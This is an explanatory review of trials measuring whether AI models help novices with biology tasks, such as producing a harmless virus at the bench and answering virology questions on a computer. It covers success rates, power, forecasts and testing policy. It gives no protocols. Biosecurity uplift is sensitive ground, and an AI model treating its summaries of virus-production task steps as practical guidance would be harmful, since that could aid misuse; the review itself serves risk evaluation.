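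Both groups could search the web, watch YouTube and read forums, but they couldn't post questions or ask anyone for help. The first group could also use models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, without the usual filters for dangerous requests. The network blocked AI tools for the second group, including the AI summaries in search results.

The trial had five tasks: measuring out tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus that can't reproduce on its own, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three were the core tasks, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

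Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked. Staff gave them a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a stock list that included materials they didn't need. They had to work out for themselves what to do and what to ask.

The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Participants handed in their samples under code names, and two couriers mixed the groups' samples before passing them on. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial began, so they couldn't switch to whichever measure looked most striking. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI companies, was one of the funders and was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

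### Four finishers with AI and five without

The table combines figures from the trial paper with those in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

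In the last row, four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

The difference was clearest in cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this favourable to them about 6% of the time, which just misses the usual 5% standard. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider and met the standard, with 79.7% of those with models succeeding against 62.5% of those without. Excluding people after random assignment could bias this comparison, although the two groups lost almost the same number, 13 and 12. Participants with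 models also succeeded about six days sooner. However, when researchers compare several tasks, one of them will quite often look this good by chance.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty and individual skill. They estimate that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could complete a task unaided, about 28 in 100 would complete it with AI. They estimate an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one registered in advance.

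The estimate is also lower than the 2.53-fold uplift that Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 4 when participants only had to write a plan. The two trials used different people and measures, but the difference is consistent with AI helping more with planning than with laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of them and behind only at the last step of joining DNA. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. The result is therefore closer to four coin tosses, which all come up heads one time in 16, than to 22 separate tosses, which would be that lopsided about once in 180,000 tries.

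A more careful analysis in the paper treats the steps of each task as a single scale of progress. Depending on the task, it gives a probability of 81% to 96% that models helped people get further. That is decent evidence of a modest benefit. Some of the people who got further might have finished with more time, though in the DNA task an early lead disappeared at the end.

### What the forecasters expected

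Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict them. The trial's designers had also made their own assumptions to decide how many people to recruit.

| Who predicted | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| The trial's designers | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate prediction | 16% | 8% | 2.0 |
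| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people would have finished. Only four did, which chance can't plausibly explain. The evidence against their uplift forecast is weaker, because they expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.3, and the trial's confidence interval extends to 2.62.

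The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the actual rates. They also expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, so their main mistake seems to have been overestimating beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was at first. There were only 17 of them, so this may not hold for virologists in general.

So only part of the forecasting error came from reading too much into the models' exam scores. That part shows in the gap between the two groups. The median forecasts put the AI group 15 percentage points ahead, but it finished about one point behind.

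Parry and colleagues later asked the forecasters to consider a more alarming result, in which a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would then rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would thus roughly double the estimated risk, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

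### Bad advice before anyone reached the bench

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why the models' exam results carried over so poorly to the lab. One is that experts write the exam questions, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, even though sick cells can be much easier to photograph than to describe. Better training might help. However, participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is weak evidence against ineffective use as an explanation, because struggling participants may have asked for more help.

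Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A video can show how to keep equipment sterile or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. More than half of the people without AI managed cell culture, far more than the designers had expected for a task they thought depended on tacit knowledge. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think the models were less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that the models would have helped.

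A reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND suggests that wrong advice was also a large part of what held novices back in the trial, which many readers took as proof that the obstacle was hands-on skill. The reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), looked at the choices people had to make before they could start joining DNA. These choices need no manual skill, so a chatbot should be good at them.

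In the group with models, 60 people got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had requested several materials, and only some were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41%, rather than the 21% calculated by assuming that all 56 had a sound plan.

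The 41% is probably too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. SecureBio also already had a view on the matter. A week earlier, its paper *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) had argued that people can learn basic bench skills in weeks. But notebooks are good evidence of what people used, and the original paper also reports that models often gave wrong answers on this task.

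The models did well on exam questions about joining DNA, which is one reason the trial included them, but they then gave beginners bad advice on the same task. This failure was partly due to how the models were prompted and what the exam questions cover. It happened before any lab work began, so the exams miss more than the manual part of laboratory work.

### How the trial could miss a doubling

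Nine people completed the core tasks. If two more people with models had finished, that group would have been ahead, at 7.8% against 6.6%.

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures). The odds in the internet group were 5 to 71, and doubling them to 10 to 71 would mean a success rate of 12.3%. If AI had helped that much, a trial of this size would have missed it nearly two times in three. The trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%.

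A rough formula gives the number of people needed in each group for 80% power. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with AI,

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. With rates of 6.6% and 12.3%, *n* is about 320 per group, four times as many people as Active Site had. The designers expected far more people to finish, so they thought groups of about 75 would be enough.

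The trial found no significant difference on a measure that could detect only a large one, and the measures with more successes mostly leaned in AI's favour, so it doesn't rule out a smaller uplift. It does make a very large effect unlikely for these tasks and models. AI Frontiers' claim that public models raise the risk by orders of magnitude would therefore need other support, such as evidence that they help with other stages of an attack or help people with more training.

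The trial also has the flaws that Ho and Berg expected of such studies. It supplied the laboratory, and its participants had less time and motivation than an attacker would. Active Site simplified the DNA task and didn't ask anyone to connect the tasks into one project, so a 5% success rate doesn't mean that 5% of novices could make a virus. The real uplift could be larger or smaller than the trial measured, depending on whether a model can help with the obstacles that the trial left out.

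Participants did most of their work with models that are now old, from the first half of 2025 or earlier, because they got GPT-5 only on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen a good deal since then, but the trial is a reason not to assume that practical help has grown at the same rate.

### Ten people at Los Alamos, and the wait for newer models

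The results of an even smaller trial leaned towards the group with AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. Over three days, the participants tried to get common laboratory bacteria to take up a gene and produce a protein from it. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

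*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the trial, reports that three of the five people with AI completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference and four of the ten would have succeeded anyway, at least three of those four would land in the AI group about 26% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that AI helped. Anthropic's pilot with eight people found no visible difference, and it is no stronger as evidence.

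The commentary takes its title from a mistake that the researchers noticed while preparing the trial. They had tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and sound, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An experienced biologist would have ignored the advice, but it badly confused the novices. The researchers switched to o1, which caused fewer such problems.

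Newer models may do better. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held back Active Site's participants, and that they handle badly worded prompts better. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12, raising the success rate in that group from 16% to 32%. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the people who chose wrongly were as good at the bench as the others.

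Nobody appears to have published a wet-lab trial of novices with 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September, relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on laboratory tasks. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the experiment.

After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than in 2025. The forecasters made these predictions before the reanalysis came out, and may have adjusted too much to a result based on nine finishers.

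### Whether novices are the right people to test

Some biosecurity writers object that the trial tested the wrong people. Someone with partial training can ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer and fix the step that is holding them up. A model should therefore help trained people well before it helps beginners, so a trial with beginners would give a late warning. Past attackers also had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to an American army scientist.

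The usual reply is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. In a country with 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists, if one person in a million in each group wanted to cause an epidemic, there would be 100 such novices and, on average, 0.1 such biologists. The biologists would be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is possible, since a novice's chance may be close to zero. The historical cases also suggest that the motive is not equally rare in both groups.

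The trial can't settle whether prior experience in biology changes how much AI helps. Experience made no detectable difference in cell culture, but nearly everyone was a beginner, with 84% scoring 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience. Such a narrow range makes any effect of experience hard to detect, just as the narrow range of GPQA scores among the best models makes them hard to tell apart.

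Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. So scientific training alone may not remove the obstacles novices faced, at least in ordinary research.

Trials with experts are harder to run because experts vary more in experience than beginners do. One may be a recent graduate and another a professor with 20 years in virology, so random groups of experts may differ a great deal unless they are large. One solution is to compare each expert's work on one task with AI to their work on a similar task without it, with half of them starting with AI and half without. The researchers would need pairs of equally hard tasks, and would have to stop people from using what they learned in the first task on the second.

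### The case for a trial every six months

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues in an essay for METR that researchers should run large trials regularly, perhaps twice a year. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so companies can no longer rely on low scores for reassurance. But a trial takes too long to run before each release, because a company has only days or a few weeks between training a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Righetti therefore wants companies to keep using question sets for each release and to use the trials to check what the scores mean.

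The trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. This comparison makes the trial look slightly better value than it is, because testers can run a question set on every new model at low cost, while a trial needs new participants each time. Righetti replies that models beat most question sets within months, after which the sets are much less useful for ruling out danger. Adding another model to a trial is also fairly cheap once the participants and laboratory are in place.

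He thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, designing and testing the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting participants. Trials with experts would take even more work, because success is harder to define when the research is new, and dual-use research needs closer supervision.

If completion rates stay low, trials of the same size would still miss moderate effects, even if run twice a year. Organisers could recruit several hundred people, allow more time, or choose a main outcome that more participants reach. The last option is the cheapest, but that outcome would be further from the complete process that people worry about. The 2025 trial does give later trials a baseline for how well novices do without AI, which researchers had disagreed about widely.

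Righetti's plan also depends on being able to reverse a release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can strengthen the safeguards if a trial later finds a problem, so he thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. He also wants companies to build and test those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because recent filters probably took months to develop. Neither measure would work for a model that anyone can download, because the company can't take back the copies.

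## The computer-based trial: large gains when the task is on a screen

The same month that Active Site published its bench trial, Scale AI and SecureBio reported a trial done entirely on computers ("in silico"). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave biology problems to novices, some of whom had AI models and others only the internet. The models were of the same generation as those in the bench trial, but they appeared to help far more.

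### Ten people for the questions and 47 for the code

Ten people, most of whom had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months. They had access to models on alternate tasks, so each person's work with and without AI could be compared. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and some Python experience, did longer coding and design tasks. Most did a single task, either with models or without.

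Participants with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. Participants without access could search the web but had to avoid AI summaries.

Six of the eight task sets consisted of questions. Participants had up to 90 minutes per question on the Virology Capabilities Test, its companion in molecular biology, a similar test on human pathogens, and LAB-Bench. They had four hours per question on Humanity's Last Exam and six hours per question on World Class Biology, whose research questions have up to five parts. The other two sets were a group of three coding tasks, with five hours for each, and Long-Form Virology, a six-part design project that could take 13 hours.

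### From 5% to 17%

After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% for novices without models and just over 17% for those with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, not of success rates.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models. Random guessing gives about 3%, so 90 minutes of searching barely helped. On the pathogen test, models raised the score from 10% to 41%.

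Four of the question sets had an expert score, and novices with models beat it on three. The table shows two of those three and the one where experts scored higher.

| Question set | Novices with models | Experts | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | 22% | 44% (o3, full test) |
| Human pathogens | 41% | 31% | 41% (average) |
| Molecular biology | 25% | 33% | 49% |

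The novices' wins over experts are less certain than their gain over the internet group. Experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and might have done better with 90. The trial also used only 60 of the virology questions, so a score of 28% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, about as large as the novices' lead over the virologists. The novices led the internet group by 23 points, more than three times the standard error of that lead.

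That calculation treats the answers as independent, but the same ten people produced all the question-set results, so a few people's habits could affect every score. Participants also knew whether they had a model. Most of those answering the written questions were hourly staff who got no reward for a right answer and could stop once they felt they were making no progress. Someone who was stuck without a model and suspected that one would have solved the problem had little reason to persist. One participant without AI complained of "resorting to Reddit". Low effort by people without a model would exaggerate the models' benefit, though it's unlikely to account for a rise from 5% to 28%.

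### The longest task showed no gain

The results for coding and design were much less consistent. On one coding task, the average score was 78% with models and 17% without. Fifteen people attempted each coding task, and these averages match seven successes out of nine and one out of six. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the group with models about 3.5% of the time. That group also did better at programming a laboratory robot, but both groups scored zero on the third coding task.

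On Long-Form Virology, the internet group averaged 58% and the group with models 53%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think the models showed no benefit because all participants were given the key scientific paper, so they had to read the right source rather than find it. One participant without AI similarly wrote that a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that required finding a lot of information. If this explanation is right, a good part of the models' help elsewhere may have been in finding the right source. But nobody did the task without the paper, so the trial can't confirm the explanation.

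Scale AI's summary of the study puts the largest gaps on "longer, more complex tasks". This is true of one five-hour coding task, but not of the longest task in the trial.

Later tests of models working alone also found that a model can do well on questions about a subject but poorly at designing a whole procedure, even when the task is entirely on a screen. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models have surpassed human level on LAB-Bench's questions about joining DNA. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) required models to produce complete plans for this kind of work, and the best of them, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 27% of the protocol-development tasks. Even with ten attempts at each, it left 14 of 50 unsolved. It seldom failed for lack of basic knowledge, and more often because its plans contained errors that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check.

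### How a person can lower a model's score

On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored about twice as high as novices using them. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 61% and assisted novices 42%. A simple calculation shows how adding a person can make the results worse.

Suppose a model working alone gets a share *m* of the questions right. The person keeps a right answer with probability *k* and corrects a wrong one with probability *c*. Together they score

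mk + (1 − m)c.

In an invented example, a person working with a model keeps 80% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones. If the model alone scores 30%, the pair score 38%, so the person helps. If it scores 50%, the pair also score 50%. If it scores 90%, the pair score only 74%, because the person has few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil.

Studies outside biology fit this pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), people worked on consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI drafts. They raised the grades of weaker models' drafts from 3.3–3.7 to about 4.3, but lowered those of the strongest models' drafts from 5–6 to the same level. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) found that people working with models did better than the models alone, and that smaller models gained the most from human involvement.

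In the biology trial, about 83% of participants with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. A novice may not know enough to check well, and on questions with several true statements, changing one item in a correct list loses the whole mark. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

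Part of the gap arises because, for several sets, Zhang and colleagues compare participants with the best model, and a novice doesn't know in advance which model that will be.

Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, with assisted novices scoring 28%, the best model 21% and the average model 11%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on "less structured, open-ended tasks", but that description doesn't fit the exam, which bans open-ended questions. The evidence is also thin. The trial used only 18 of the exam's questions, so 28% corresponds to five right answers, and two fewer would have put the novices behind the best model. Some participants had also found exam questions online, which led the organisers to stop collecting data on this set early.

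### What a score without a person measures

Someone who pastes a well-written exam question into a model and copies out the reply will get the same score as the model. In the trial, novices using models scored lower than the models alone on several question sets. The trial tests the elicitation premise, that users can draw out the model's skills, but not whether the questions cover the skills an attacker or a scientist needs, or whether a lack of those skills is what holds people back.

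The gap between assisted novices and models alone could also shrink without a new model, because people learn when to defer to the model. Righetti writes in an essay for METR that trials in general measure a model's ability together with people's skill at using it. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A model's developer therefore can't treat the score of today's assisted novices as an upper limit on what users will achieve.

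But complete trust also leads to errors. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Without an answer key, they couldn't easily tell which of those answers to act on.

The loss can be even larger when the user has to describe the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group using sources of their own choice. The researchers attribute this to the interaction between users and models, and found that neither medical exams nor tests with simulated patients had predicted it. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, but the experiment shows that a model doesn't always help people, even on a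 written task with a definite answer.

### Why the two trials disagree

The table gives odds ratios for both trials so that they can be compared fairly, with those for the bench trial calculated from its success rates.

| | Computer-based trial | Bench trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions |
| What they started with | A written problem | A goal and a stocked laboratory |
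| What counted as success | A correct answer or design | A sample that passed a laboratory test |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 6.6% on all three core tasks, 7% to 78% on single tasks |
| Odds ratio | 4.16 | About 0.8 on all three core tasks, 0.8 to 1.8 on single tasks |

Different baselines explain some of the contrast. In cell culture, 55% of people succeeded without AI, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied the success rate by only 1.8. Odds ratios don't have this limit, yet the highest one at the bench, also for cell culture, was far below 4.16. The 95% range for cell culture is wide, though, from about 0.9 to 3.5, and it overlaps with the range for the computer-based trial.

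Active Site also points to the bench trial's main outcome, which required success at all three core tasks. This makes a benefit harder to detect, but not smaller. If AI raised the success rate on each task by a quarter, and the tasks were independent, the rate of success at all three would nearly double, since 1.25³ is 1.95. The combined outcome helps explain why the trial found no significant difference, but not why the gains on single tasks were modest.

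Physical work alone doesn't explain the modest gains either. If AI raises the share of people with a sound plan from 5% to 17%, and 40% of people with a sound plan succeed at the bench, the final success rate rises from 2% to 6.8%. The gap shrinks from 12 points to about 5, but AI still multiplies success by 3.4. For that ratio to fall, AI must help less with planning, or people who planned with it must carry out their plans less successfully than people who planned without it.

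The models seem to have helped less with planning. Hong and colleagues found that, in the DNA task, people with models first requested materials sooner but asked for the right ones at about the same rate as the internet group. This fits Rodriguez and colleagues' finding that many of them went wrong before any bench work began. Questions in the computer-based trial came with the relevant facts and often a list of possible answers, whereas novices at the bench had to find the facts and write the questions themselves.

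Much of the disagreement therefore probably comes from the choice of which outcome to measure. But the important difference seems to be between answering a prepared question and getting a whole procedure to work, and some of that procedure is done on a screen.

Differences in the participants, their time and the feedback they got could also partly explain why AI looked more useful in the computer-based trial. Half of the people at the bench were studying biological subjects, and those without AI had eight weeks to watch videos, see their experiments fail and try again. In the computer-based trial, the internet group usually had 90 minutes, and nobody told them whether an answer was right. Some people in that trial also had experience testing models and writing prompts, whereas everyone at the bench took only a four-hour course.

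Medicine shows a similar contrast between written cases and clinical practice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model chose the right main diagnosis in 77.5% of written test cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others, with no significant difference after adjustment. But the clinicians were more experienced than the students, and AI had little room to improve the result because so few treatments failed.

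Neither biology trial gave the same people both kinds of task. To do so, researchers could randomly assign novices to work with or without models, ask them written questions about a laboratory procedure, and then have them plan and carry out that procedure. If the models' advantage disappeared at the planning stage, a lack of manual skill could not explain the loss.
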